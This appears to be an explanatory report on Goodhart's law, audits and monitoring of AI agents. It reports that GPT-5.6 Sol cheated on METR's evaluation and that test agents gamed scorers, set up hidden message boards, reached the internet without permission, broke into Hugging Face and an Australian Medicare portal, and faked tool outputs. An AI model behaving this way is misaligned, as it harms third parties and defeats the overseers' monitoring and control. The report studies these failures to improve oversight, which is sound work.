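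Companies face similar pressure from outside. At the NIST workshops on monitoring, participants named Goodhart's law as a major difficulty even where an organisation has balanced its incentives carefully. Rao and colleagues also collected reasons why companies avoid monitoring. Customers may not want to pay for it. Internal approval for a field study of users can take months, and the organisation may face legal trouble if it discloses what it finds. A company that looks hard for problems will also record more of them than a competitor that never looked, so customers who choose the vendor with fewer recorded problems will favour the competitor.

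Aviation has dealt with part of this problem by protecting people who report. In December 1974, a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same mistake on the same approach and had told their airline, but the warning did not reach the TWA pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, then set up a confidential reporting system and asked NASA to run it, because NASA has no power to punish pilots.

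Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have sent NASA reports of mistakes and near misses. NASA removes the names before it shares the reports. The FAA doesn't use these reports to punish people, and it normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person filed a report within ten days. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

Because reports to NASA's aviation reporting system are voluntary, nobody can calculate from them how often a mistake occurs, and NASA warns readers against trying. A company that copied the scheme for its AI agents would learn more about what goes wrong, but it would have to stop using the number of reports as a score. To estimate the incident rate, it would need a separate measure, such as a random sample of the agents' emails. Protected reporting's contribution to aviation safety is also hard to isolate, because aircraft,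 training and warning systems improved over the same decades.

### When an AI system games its own test

Developers train AI models to get high scores, and a model can learn to do so in ways the developers didn't intend. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set adversarial effects aside because the models it studied were not powerful enough to manipulate their scorer, and warned that its results might no longer hold once models were. By June 2026, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, could not get a reliable measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often.

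METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the test has more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had tested with its standard agent software. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

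| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The way cheating is scored can change a model's time horizon, which is the task length at which its success rate crosses 50%. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length. It succeeds honestly in four, fails honestly in three and cheats in three. Its success rate is 4/10, or 40%, if cheating counts as failure, 4/7, or 57%, if the cheating attempts are excluded, and 7/10, or 70%, if cheating counts as success. Its time horizon is therefore below this length under the first rule and above it under the other two.

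Leaving out the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several long tasks that would have been among the most informative, so it was not a neutral compromise. None of the rules shows what the model would have achieved without cheating. If it cheated only where it would otherwise have failed, the usual rule is right. The 11.3-hour figure is too low if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly, and may be too high if METR missed some of the cheating.

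METR considered none of the figures robust. It relied instead on test scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and concluded that the model was not far ahead of other leading models. It also thinks that test prompts and the exact wording of instructions influence how often models cheat, so a cheating rate partly reflects the test.

In its post, METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model's misbehaviour was easy to see, because OpenAI would then probably notice worse tendencies too. METR might become more worried if a later model showed far fewer faults, since that model might have learned to evade detection. A count of detected violations can therefore fall because a model behaves better or because it hides its violations better. METR adds that an ordinary test before release can't determine which is true, because that requires deep access to the developer's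 internal systems.

This also explains why METR praised OpenAI for not training the model against its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. If developers penalised a model for writing that it planned to cheat, it might learn to cheat without writing down the plan, which would make the chain of thought less useful as a signal.

A fine can deter a company, and staff may report more if their manager drops the bonus, but such responses don't work on models. Developers can only change a model's behaviour by changing its training, instructions or surroundings. Each time they train on what their detector found, they risk teaching the model to behave in ways the detector misses.

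### Remedies and the evidence for them

*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018) discusses secrecy, randomisation, a mix of different metrics, and choosing the metric only after the event. Each has drawbacks, and the evidence for these methods is uneven.

Keeping a threshold secret is supposed to prevent gaming, because people can't aim at a number they don't know. Bevan and Hood compare this to speed cameras. Drivers may know where the cameras are, but not which ones are switched on or what speed triggers them. They suggest that regulators publish the procedure in advance and the details afterwards. Their strongest example is Harold Shipman, an English doctor who murdered at least 215 patients between 1975 and 1998. A statistical check of death rates, run on old data, would have identified him in 1988. Bevan and Hood think that if Shipman had known of such a check and its threshold,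 he would probably have kept his numbers below it.

That is a plausible argument about one unusual man, but they offer no trial of secret targets. Secrecy also makes it harder for honest staff to work towards what the company wants. A hidden test for AI models loses its value once its questions get into the training data. Changing the test regularly helps, but it makes this year's score hard to compare with last year's.

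Random audits have better support. Suppose staff have falsified the approval records of 100 out of 10,000 emails, and an auditor examines a random 5% closely enough to recognise a false record. The chance of missing all 100 is about 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. A British audit body made spot checks at 41 health organisations in 2002 and found reporting errors at 19 of them, including deliberate misreporting at three. But if the company hides a single serious incident, the same 5% sample has a 95% chance of missing it. Random checks are good at exposing routine falsification but would probably not have caught an omission like Cruise's. To catch that, an auditor has to compare the company's account of every serious event with the underlying recordings.

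Inspectors can get tip-offs from staff during visits, which they can't get by checking data. Bevan and Hood cite a finding that nursing home inspectors in the United States and Australia rarely left a home without a useful one.

Using several measures helps if improving one dishonestly makes another worse. A company that counts the harmful actions its filter blocks could also count the harmless ones it blocks by mistake, so that a manager gains nothing by simply tightening the filter. The eye hospital would have looked much worse if the government had also measured delays to follow-up appointments. Adding measures is not enough by itself. The English star ratings combined about 50 kinds of target, yet one study found no relationship between a hospital's rating and the quality of its intensive care for adults. Bevan and Hood cite an economic model in which neither a few good measures nor many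 poor ones prevent serious distortion if important parts of the job remain unmeasured.

The remaining remedy is to have someone else do the measuring. In 2004–05, hospitals' official figures showed 96% of emergency patients within the four-hour waiting limit, but only 77% of patients in an independent survey said they had waited less than four hours. For an AI company, independent measurement would mean having an independent party write the logs and an outsider run the tests.

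An outside evaluator can still depend on the company it evaluates. METR discloses that it tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result and both sides understood the review as a check for confidential information. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that rested on non-public information, and METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

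When the law requires outside audits, as Illinois's SB 315 does, a company can't decline them, but their reliability still depends on who picks and pays the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law already required many factories to hire outside pollution auditors (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Under the usual system, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, but 59% actually did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, much like the ambulance times.

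For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people re-check some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell which one mattered most. Measuring smoke is also much simpler than judging how a company governs an AI system. Still, the result is unusually direct evidence that an audit requirement can fail when the audited company is the auditor's customer, and that different arrangements can fix much of the problem.

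### When a gameable measure is better than none

Defenders of targets can reply that every measure can be gamed and that managing without measures would be worse. The English record gives them some support. According to official figures, almost no patients in England in March 2003 had been waiting more than a year for planned hospital treatment. The share was 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which had star ratings. Nicholas Timmins, quoted in an LSE account of Bevan's research, had "no doubt" that the English approach worked.

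Some of the reported improvement in England was not real. Nine health organisations had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, which affected nearly 6,000 patient records. But in emergency departments, the share of patients who said they waited less than four hours rose from 69% to 77% in two years. Patients had no bonuses at stake, so their answers suggest that the service did improve, although 77% was well below the official figure of 96%.

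El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of pushing a measure higher depends on how often the gap between the measure and the goal is extremely large. If it often is, pushing the measure as high as possible can damage the goal, which they call the strong form of Goodhart's law. In the weak form, further pressure is merely useless.

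If cheating can add only a little to a score, a very high score generally still requires good work. An ambulance service that rounds nine minutes down to eight still has to arrive in nine. But when cheating can add an enormous amount, the highest scores will mostly go to whoever cheats best. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon rose from 11 hours to more than 270 when cheating counted as success, so a customer who chose models by that figure could easily end up with the one that cheats most. It also matters how much harm is done to things the measure leaves out. Shorter waits for new eye patients were not worth it if other patients lost their sight as a result.

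A target that improves the work may still make the resulting figure weaker evidence. The email company could be right to reward its teams for investigating alerts quickly, since most teams may respond by working faster and only a few by closing alerts unread. But before the company shows customers its response times as proof of good oversight, someone with no stake in the bonus should reopen a random sample of the closed alerts.

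## What did the records show and miss in the 2026 AI agent incidents?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's systems recorded much of what the agents did, but the company didn't work out that its agents were responsible until a week after the break-in ended. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic also searched their older records and found intrusions they had missed.

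Records can fail to prevent harm in four ways: the software doesn't record the event, nobody reads the entry, someone reads it but misjudges what it means, or someone understands it but doesn't act. More logging helps only with the first.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI meant them to work separately and without direct internet access. In August, OpenAI published a technical report with a timeline of what happened.

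| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed and did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Began leaving each other messages in an internal software store | OpenAI reports no reaction |
| About 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw message activity and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Scanned the internal network | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
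| 4–5 July | Overloaded the software store, which they already controlled | A second alert led responders to take the store offline and close the gaps they knew about |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | OpenAI had just resumed its cyber evaluations |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut off access |
| 16–17 July | – | Hugging Face announced the intrusion, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
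| 19 July | Took over parts of OpenAI's own systems | A third alert led responders to stop the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | – | OpenAI connected its agents with the Hugging Face intrusion |

On 27 June the monitoring tool detected a network scan, and responders traced it to ExploitGym. They also found that the agents were using the software store to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The run continued anyway, and the attack on Hugging Face began two weeks later. OpenAI does not say why it let the run continue. Network scanning is roughly what one would expect in a test of hacking skills, which may be why nobody treated it as an emergency.

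On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to the store. The responders repaired the store and revoked the agents' credentials. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered, even though responders had found it eight days earlier. OpenAI resumed the evaluations on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight (UTC) that night.

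In its first public account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face with stopping the intrusion but also wrote that its own security team had discovered the anomalous activity. The alert on 19 July fits that description, but it concerned later activity on OpenAI's systems, and at first nobody connected it with Hugging Face. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said OpenAI noticed the hacking only well after the threat was contained, and OpenAI's later timeline supports their account.

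The two companies needed each other's records to work out what had happened. Hugging Face had a log of the attack but didn't know which model was behind it. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials, and that it had found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

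### What investigators could reconstruct

The records were very informative once people knew what to look for. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company uses a language model to sort its security telemetry, and a combination of signals exposed the intrusion. Other AI agents then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events to work out the order of the attack and which credentials it had touched. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of days.

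The attack took place over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a person within minutes on "any day of the week", which suggests that its weekend cover had been weaker.

The most detailed reconstruction comes from two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, who spent six days at OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, drew mostly on a copy of the main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and on about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and chain of thought. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. They could also trace how individual agents assigned work to others.

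To check how complete the transcripts were, they picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Some of the rest was missing because the agents' working environments had restarted and wiped recent entries.

The transcripts also showed why the agents acted as they did, which a log of actions can't show. Hugging Face believed that the agents were trying to steal the test solutions, according to a passage quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). After reading the agents' reasoning, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the main aim was to learn how the automatic scorer worked in order to fool it. This matters for preventing a repeat, because better protection for the solutions would not have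 removed that motive.

The investigators found falsified tool call results in at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%. In one case an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST". All the cases they found were small and obvious experiments, though they couldn't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. This is hard to reconcile with the 96 transcripts, unless those logs differ from the ones the investigators received.

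OpenAI limited the investigation to 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The investigators' main analysis therefore covers 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the warnings in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The investigation also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and response. It is strong evidence of what the agents did during one week, but it can't show why people at OpenAI failed to stop them. The only detailed account of who saw the warnings comes from OpenAI itself.

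### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It was looking up public spending on medicine for an internal test. Jose and Thomas (2026) report in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* that the portal holds aggregated data and that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

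OpenAI discovered its agent's access in mid-August, while reviewing older training and evaluation activity because of the Hugging Face incident. It told the Australian government on 10 September. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed this delay to "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI took about eight weeks to discover the access and about four more to tell the government, so the notice came 84 days after the access.

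The warning then moved slowly through the government. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which relies on Guardian reporting, describes an email to a public inbox that the agency Services Australia checked once a day. Staff read the email on 11 September and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, on 15 September. They first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. OpenAI has since acknowledged that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

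The government's systems didn't detect the access either. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the portal had blocked the agent before it found a way around. If the portal logged those refusals, monitoring software could have looked for a series of them followed by a successful request. The Australian inquiry will examine why nobody noticed. Until it reports, outsiders can't tell whether the portal failed to record the access or nobody read the entries.

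### Six runs among 141,006

OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a model broke into a real organisation's systems in six of those runs. Four of the six affected the same organisation, so Anthropic counts three incidents.

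The models were doing exercises in which they had to break into a machine on a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told them in its instructions that they had no internet access. They did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that ran the practice network, and neither company knew.

The transcripts often contained plain evidence. In all four runs that affected one organisation, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the target was real, and then continued the attack. Another model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. In the third incident, a model scanned about 9,000 targets before it broke into a company's application.

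The earliest incidents date from April, so evidence of them had gone unnoticed for about 12 to 16 weeks when Anthropic began its review on 23 July. Anthropic found suspicious transcripts that day and identified all three incidents the next day. It notified the three organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not noticed anything, so a lack of complaints would not have been evidence that the evaluations were safe.

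A company that can't read every run might read a random sample instead. If it reads a share f of the runs, the chance of including at least one of the six affected runs is approximately

1 − (1 − f)⁶.

The table assumes that a reviewer always recognises an affected run. Its last column gives the ratio between the chance of finding nothing in the sample at a company with no affected runs and the chance at a company with six.

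| Share of runs read | Runs read | Chance of at least one affected run | Chance of a run from every incident | Strength of a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,410 | 6% | Under 0.001% | 1.06 |
| 10% | 14,101 | 47% | 0.3% | 1.9 |
| 39.3% | About 55,400 | 95% | 13% | 20 |

A clean 1% sample would have been almost no evidence against six affected runs, because it was nearly as likely with six affected runs as with none. It would still have supported a looser bound. By the rule of three, 1,410 clean runs put the number of affected runs below about 300 out of 141,006, which is about fifty times the number Anthropic found.

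Anthropic would have had to read about 39% of all runs to be 95% sure of including at least one affected run. It would probably still have missed at least one of the three incidents, because two of them consisted of a single run each. To be 95% sure of including all three incidents, it would have had to read about 97.5% of the runs.

A targeted search did better because the affected runs all had contact with the internet, and ordinary runs should have had none. If a search for signs of such contact picked out 500 runs, including all six affected ones, reviewers who read those 500 would find every incident. If they read 500 runs chosen at random instead, they would have only a 2% chance of finding at least one.

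But someone has to know what to search for. Anthropic and its partner believed that the models had no internet access, so they had no obvious reason to look for it until OpenAI's disclosure. A targeted search can also miss affected runs that don't match its terms, so the true total may be higher than the six Anthropic had found by 30 July. A random sample can turn up common problems that nobody thought to search for. For rare problems, a company could write down what it assumes about each test, such as "no run reaches the internet", and have software check every run for evidence against it.

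### Where the records failed

| Failure | Examples from the incidents |
|---|---|
| Not recorded | Restarts erased some agent activity from the transcripts |
| Not read | Anthropic's earliest affected runs, from April to July; OpenAI's evidence of the Medicare access, from June to August |
| Misread | OpenAI's leaders did not understand the significance of the message board in early July |
| Not acted on | An OpenAI team saw forbidden internet access in late May, and on-call staff let the run continue on 27 June; OpenAI knew about the Medicare access for weeks before it told the government |

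Some cases are hard to classify. The on-call staff on 27 June had the main facts but seem to have underestimated the danger, so one could also call their decision a misreading. It is unclear what the team that saw the internet access in May understood or whom it told. The distinction still matters in practice, because a program that reads every transcript could have found the earliest of Anthropic's six runs in April, but on 27 June people had already read the evidence.

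Missing records don't seem to have caused the main delays at OpenAI or Anthropic. That doesn't make them a minor problem in general, because both companies found the older incidents by searching their records, and those searches would miss any intrusion that left no entry.

The companies' records were much better for reconstructing incidents than for providing assurance while a system was still running. Investigators already know that something happened and roughly when, so Wijk and colleagues could search for transcripts that mentioned the message board, then spend days checking sources against each other. Someone monitoring a live system doesn't know whether anything has happened and may have only minutes to decide whether to stop it.

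A report of no known incidents is only as informative as the search behind it. In June, Anthropic could have truthfully reported that it knew of no break-ins during its evaluations, despite the April incidents, because nobody had looked for them.

Stored records still have some value for assurance before anyone reads them, because people can use them later to check a company's claims. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after 30 days, it would have lost the April runs before the review began. A customer who learns that a company keeps complete transcripts has reason to expect that the company can investigate an incident, but not necessarily that it would notice one.

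### The cost of reading everything

Most of the transcripts from the Hugging Face attack were very long, often many millions of tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read one million tokens of English text, or about 750,000 words. Even if each of the 1,300 transcripts were only one million tokens long, reading them all would take one person 65,000 hours, or about 36 years of full-time work. Much of the material is also harder to read than ordinary English because the agents wrote to each other in dense abbreviations.

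Wijk and colleagues therefore left most of the reading to AI agents. They estimate that they used about $400,000 in credits for OpenAI's models, or roughly $300 per transcript. OpenAI provided the credits for free and raised its usual limits so that the investigators could process up to 400 million tokens a minute. The evaluations had launched tens of thousands of agents, and analysing 20,000 transcripts at the same price would cost about $6 million.

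Routine review should take much less work than these investigations did. The investigators ran many different analyses and had to follow conversations between hundreds of agents, whereas a monitor might read each transcript once and answer a few fixed questions. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in two days. But people still have to check what a monitor flags. If it wrongly flagged one run in a thousand, Anthropic's reviewers would have had 141 false alarms to read, which is manageable, but at one in a hundred they would have had 1,410.

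Companies also need suitable tools before an incident starts. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It had to switch to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers. Companies also need someone available to respond, including on nights and weekends, which costs money even when nothing happens.

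### Would better automated review close the gap?

At the time of the attack, OpenAI used AI monitors to read agents' chains of thought, but mainly for its staff's internal coding work and not for research runs like these. According to its technical report, OpenAI's current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

This is plausible, because the agents often stated openly in their reasoning what they were doing. The same was true in Anthropic's four runs, where a monitor only needed to notice that the model had recognised a real target. Automated review could probably fix most "not read" failures, and Hugging Face's detection shows that it can work during a live attack.

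OpenAI's claim is a judgement made after its staff had studied the incident, and the report does not give the monitor's false alarm rate on ordinary runs. A fairer test would use incidents that the monitor's developers had never seen.

OpenAI's staff had seen similar behaviour in late May, about six weeks before the breach, and an alert followed on 27 June, two weeks before it. The new monitor would have warned them about this attack one day ahead, which would have helped only if responders had reacted differently. OpenAI now expects responders to pause a run if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, and this rule may matter more than the new monitor.

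The AI agents that Wijk and colleagues used to analyze the records also made errors that a monitor might repeat. One missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two datasets. They often accepted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The model doing the analysis, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies in its reports, but weren't confident that they would have caught them.

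A company could test its monitoring and its staff together by staging an incident. It could have a harmless agent leave messages for other agents during an ordinary evaluation, without telling the people on call, and measure how long someone takes to stop the run. If the software raises an alert after five minutes but the run is still going the next day, the problem is the response to the alert, and a better detector won't fix it.

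## How should confidence fall as evidence weakens?

Suppose an auditor picked 98 of the email agent's March messages at random and confirmed that a person had properly reviewed each one. The company may still cite that audit in October, when the result deserves less confidence. Less confidence can mean either that the company no longer knows whether people review the emails or that it has found out they don't.

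### Five ways evidence weakens

The March audit can become weaker evidence in three ways. It can go out of date, since reviewers may have left or grown careless and nobody has checked since. The system or its use can change, for example when the vendor replaces the model or the company lets the agent write to customers as well as suppliers. Records can also go missing, so that nobody can repeat the audit for August. In each case the company knows less than it did, so its uncertainty should rise, but it has no new reason to think the claim is false.

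A violation does give it such a reason. If an auditor finds that emails went out unreviewed in September, disbelief should rise.

Sources can also conflict. The approval log may show that user 17 reviewed forty drafts on a day when the holiday calendar lists them as away. At least one record is wrong, and until someone finds out which, the conflict should mostly raise uncertainty.

If a company loses its August log, claims about that month's reviews become less certain, but the claim that the company keeps complete logs is false. If someone deleted the log just after a supplier complained, the deletion is also evidence that something went wrong.

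A single confidence score of 75% doesn't show whether the company needs fresh evidence to resolve uncertainty or a repair to address disbelief.

### Assurance cases that respond to telemetry

Engineers traditionally write an assurance case before a system goes into use and review it occasionally afterwards. In *ACCESS*, Wei, Foster and colleagues (2024) note that a change to any design or test document behind the case may invalidate it, and cite a study in which practitioners tracked such changes mostly by hand. Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed the dynamic safety case in 2015, according to Herd and Heinemann (2026) in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*. With this approach, engineers identify where the argument is uncertain, analyse operating data on those points, and update their confidence in the affected claims.

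UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, requires safety performance indicators. Each indicator compares a measurement with a threshold and is tied to a specific claim in the safety case. If the measurement breaches the threshold, the claim is false.

For the email agent, the top claim might be that wrong delivery dates rarely reach suppliers. One supporting claim is that reviewers catch most errors. The company plants 50 errors a month among the drafts, and the indicator requires reviewers to catch at least 40. In October they catch 31, so the supporting claim fails. The company investigates and finds that two reviewers have left and the others have twice as many drafts to read. It can hire more reviewers, let the agent send fewer emails, or rewrite the argument so it doesn't rely on reviewers. The top claim may still be true, because a separate program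 checks every date against the delivery schedule, but the argument for it now depends on that program alone.

The absence of a breach is much weaker evidence. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that a claim can be false while its indicator shows no breach, because the indicator detects only some of the ways the claim can fail. Large safety cases also contain too many claims for each to have an indicator. The paper therefore proposes "meta-SPIs", which monitor the indicators. One raises an alarm when a loss occurs even though no lower-level indicator had crossed its threshold. If a supplier receives a wrong date while every indicator is green, the company learns only after the harm that its indicators are missing something.

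UL 4600 also requires companies to record which version of the system each indicator's data came from. Without that record, a company can't tell which data a model update has made obsolete.

### From a failing safeguard to the risk of an accident

A breach shows which claim is in doubt, but not how much danger the breach adds. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) addresses this by connecting each measurement to a risk model, which estimates the chance of an accident from how often the accident's triggers occur and how reliably each safeguard works.

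Their example is an aircraft that steers itself along a runway using a camera. If something obscures the runway markings, a safeguard should switch off the camera-based guidance. It worked in 24 of 32 flight tests, or 75%. To get aircraft off the runway sooner, the operators then let the system wait longer before switching off. In the next ten taxi runs, the safeguard fails four times by its original standard. A Bayesian update adds the new counts to the old ones:

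(24 + 6) / (32 + 10) ≈ 71.4%.

The estimated frequency of obscured markings also rises, from 5% to 6.7%. With both changes, the modeled chance of leaving the side of the runway rises from 1.60 to 2.39 in 100,000, a factor of 1.49. The risk stays in the "low" category, so a dashboard that displays only categories would show no change. If the operators also delay emergency braking, the modeled chance rises to about 24 in 100,000, fifteen times the original figure. This increase may occur before any aircraft has left the runway.

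Denney and Pai describe practical drift, in which people relax one safeguard after another because nothing bad has happened yet. They insist on counting failures by the original standard even after operators relax it. The same rule would stop the email company from improving its figures by redefining "reviewed".

The numbers are invented for illustration, but they show two problems with the method. The 32 tests predate the change to the safeguard, so adding the counts mixes evidence about two versions. The variance of the estimate even falls, from 0.0057 to 0.0047, so the estimate becomes more certain just after the safeguard has changed. The ten later runs alone give 60%, with a 95% range of about 26% to 88%. The two updates also rely on inconsistent accounts of those runs. The first counts six successful switch-offs, while the second assumes that the markings were obscured only on the four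 runs with failures. Either assumption, applied consistently, gives a ratio above 1.49.

The example's indicator allows at most two failures in ten runs. A safeguard that still works 75% of the time, as it did in the tests, would breach that limit in 47% of ten-run periods. Denney and Pai deliberately chose a demanding limit, but that choice makes UL 4600's rule look too strict. When a threshold is this close to normal performance, a breach is evidence against the claim but far from a refutation of it.

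### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty as numbers

Subjective logic, a framework set out in a 2016 book by Audun Jøsang, keeps the two kinds of lost confidence apart. It divides an opinion about a statement into belief (b), disbelief (d) and uncertainty (u), where

b + d + u = 1.

After r favourable and s unfavourable observations,

b = r / (r + s + 2), d = s / (r + s + 2), u = 2 / (r + s + 2).

The 2 represents initial ignorance. With no observations at all, uncertainty is 1.

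The March audit has r = 98 and s = 0, which gives a belief of 0.98 and an uncertainty of 0.02. The company could represent ageing by halving r after every fixed period, so that the 98 checks count as 49 fresh ones after one period and 24.5 after two.

| Times halved | Effective r | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98 | 0.980 | 0 | 0.020 |
| 1 | 49 | 0.961 | 0 | 0.039 |
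| 2 | 24.5 | 0.925 | 0 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 12.25 | 0.860 | 0 | 0.140 |
| 4 | 6.13 | 0.754 | 0 | 0.246 |
| 5 | 3.06 | 0.605 | 0 | 0.395 |
| 6 | 1.53 | 0.434 | 0 | 0.566 |
| 7 | 0.77 | 0.277 | 0 | 0.723 |

Belief turns into uncertainty, slowly at first because 49 clean checks are nearly as informative as 98, and disbelief stays at zero throughout.

Suppose instead that the evidence is fresh but the auditor found 30 unreviewed emails as well as the 98 reviewed ones. Belief is 98/130, or 0.754, exactly the same as after four halvings, but disbelief is 0.231 and uncertainty is only 0.015. The company with the old evidence should repeat its audit, while the one with the unreviewed emails already knows that it has a problem.

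Halving s along with r would be a mistake. The disbelief assigned to the second company would fade into uncertainty over a year in which the company fixed nothing, so the company could wait until its violations no longer counted. Old violations should lose weight only once the company has changed whatever caused them.

The formulas also describe a rate. With 98 reviewed emails and one unreviewed, disbelief is about 0.01. That is reasonable for the claim that a person reviewed a random email whose status nobody has checked, but too low for the claim that a person reviews every email, which the one unreviewed email disproves.

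They also give misleading results when sources conflict. Suppose one auditor reports 98 reviewed emails out of 98, and another, sampling the same month, reports none out of 98. Adding their counts gives a belief of 0.495, a disbelief of 0.495 and an uncertainty of 0.01. The result looks like precise knowledge that people review half the emails, but one of the auditors has almost certainly made a mistake. Someone has to check that two sources are compatible before adding their counts.

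### Updating confidence while a system runs

Herd and Heinemann use subjective logic to update a safety case as a car drives. Their example is software that detects traffic cones so that a driving system can recognise roadworks. In pre-deployment tests, the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106. The formulas turn these counts into a belief of 0.956 in the claim about the detector's performance. Herd and Heinemann then add some uncertainty by hand because the test data may be imperfect.

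During a drive, the indicator checks each camera frame. A frame counts as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. After every ten frames, the software computes a new opinion ω_SPI from the violations and the good frames, and uses it to update the opinion ω about the claim:

ω′ = ¬ω_SPI ⊠ (ω ⊕ ω_SPI).

The operation ⊕ adds the new counts to the old ones, as a Bayesian update would. The symbol ¬ swaps belief and disbelief, and ⊠ then moves some of the claim's belief to disbelief while leaving uncertainty unchanged. The amount of belief moved increases with the number of violations in the ten frames.

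Suppose a claim starts with 98 good observations and the next ten-frame window includes three violations. Adding the counts gives 105 good and 3 bad observations, and a belief of 0.955. The disbelief for the window alone is 3/12, or 25%. If the penalty moves 25% of the belief to disbelief, belief drops to 0.716 and disbelief rises to 0.266. It would then take about 58 windows without a violation to bring belief back to 0.955.

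The researchers ran the method in a driving simulator. In one scene the detector missed several cones, probably because they partly hid one another. Belief in the claim dropped and then recovered slowly. In a stretch without violations, belief rose and uncertainty fell. After a short night-time drive, some uncertainty remained because the drive supplied few frames. The method therefore behaves as intended, but the researchers did not test whether the resulting confidence matches how often the claim is true.

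They deliberately depart from Bayesian updating because a violation may need a quick response, while a good frame is only weak evidence. The drawback is that the result depends on how someone groups the data. The table continues the example with 100 new frames, three of them violations.

| How the software processes the 100 frames | Final belief |
|---|---|
| Adds the counts, with no penalty | 0.975 |
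| One window of 100 frames | 0.946 |
| Ten windows of ten, all three violations in the first | 0.844 |
| Ten windows of ten, all three violations in the last | 0.731 |

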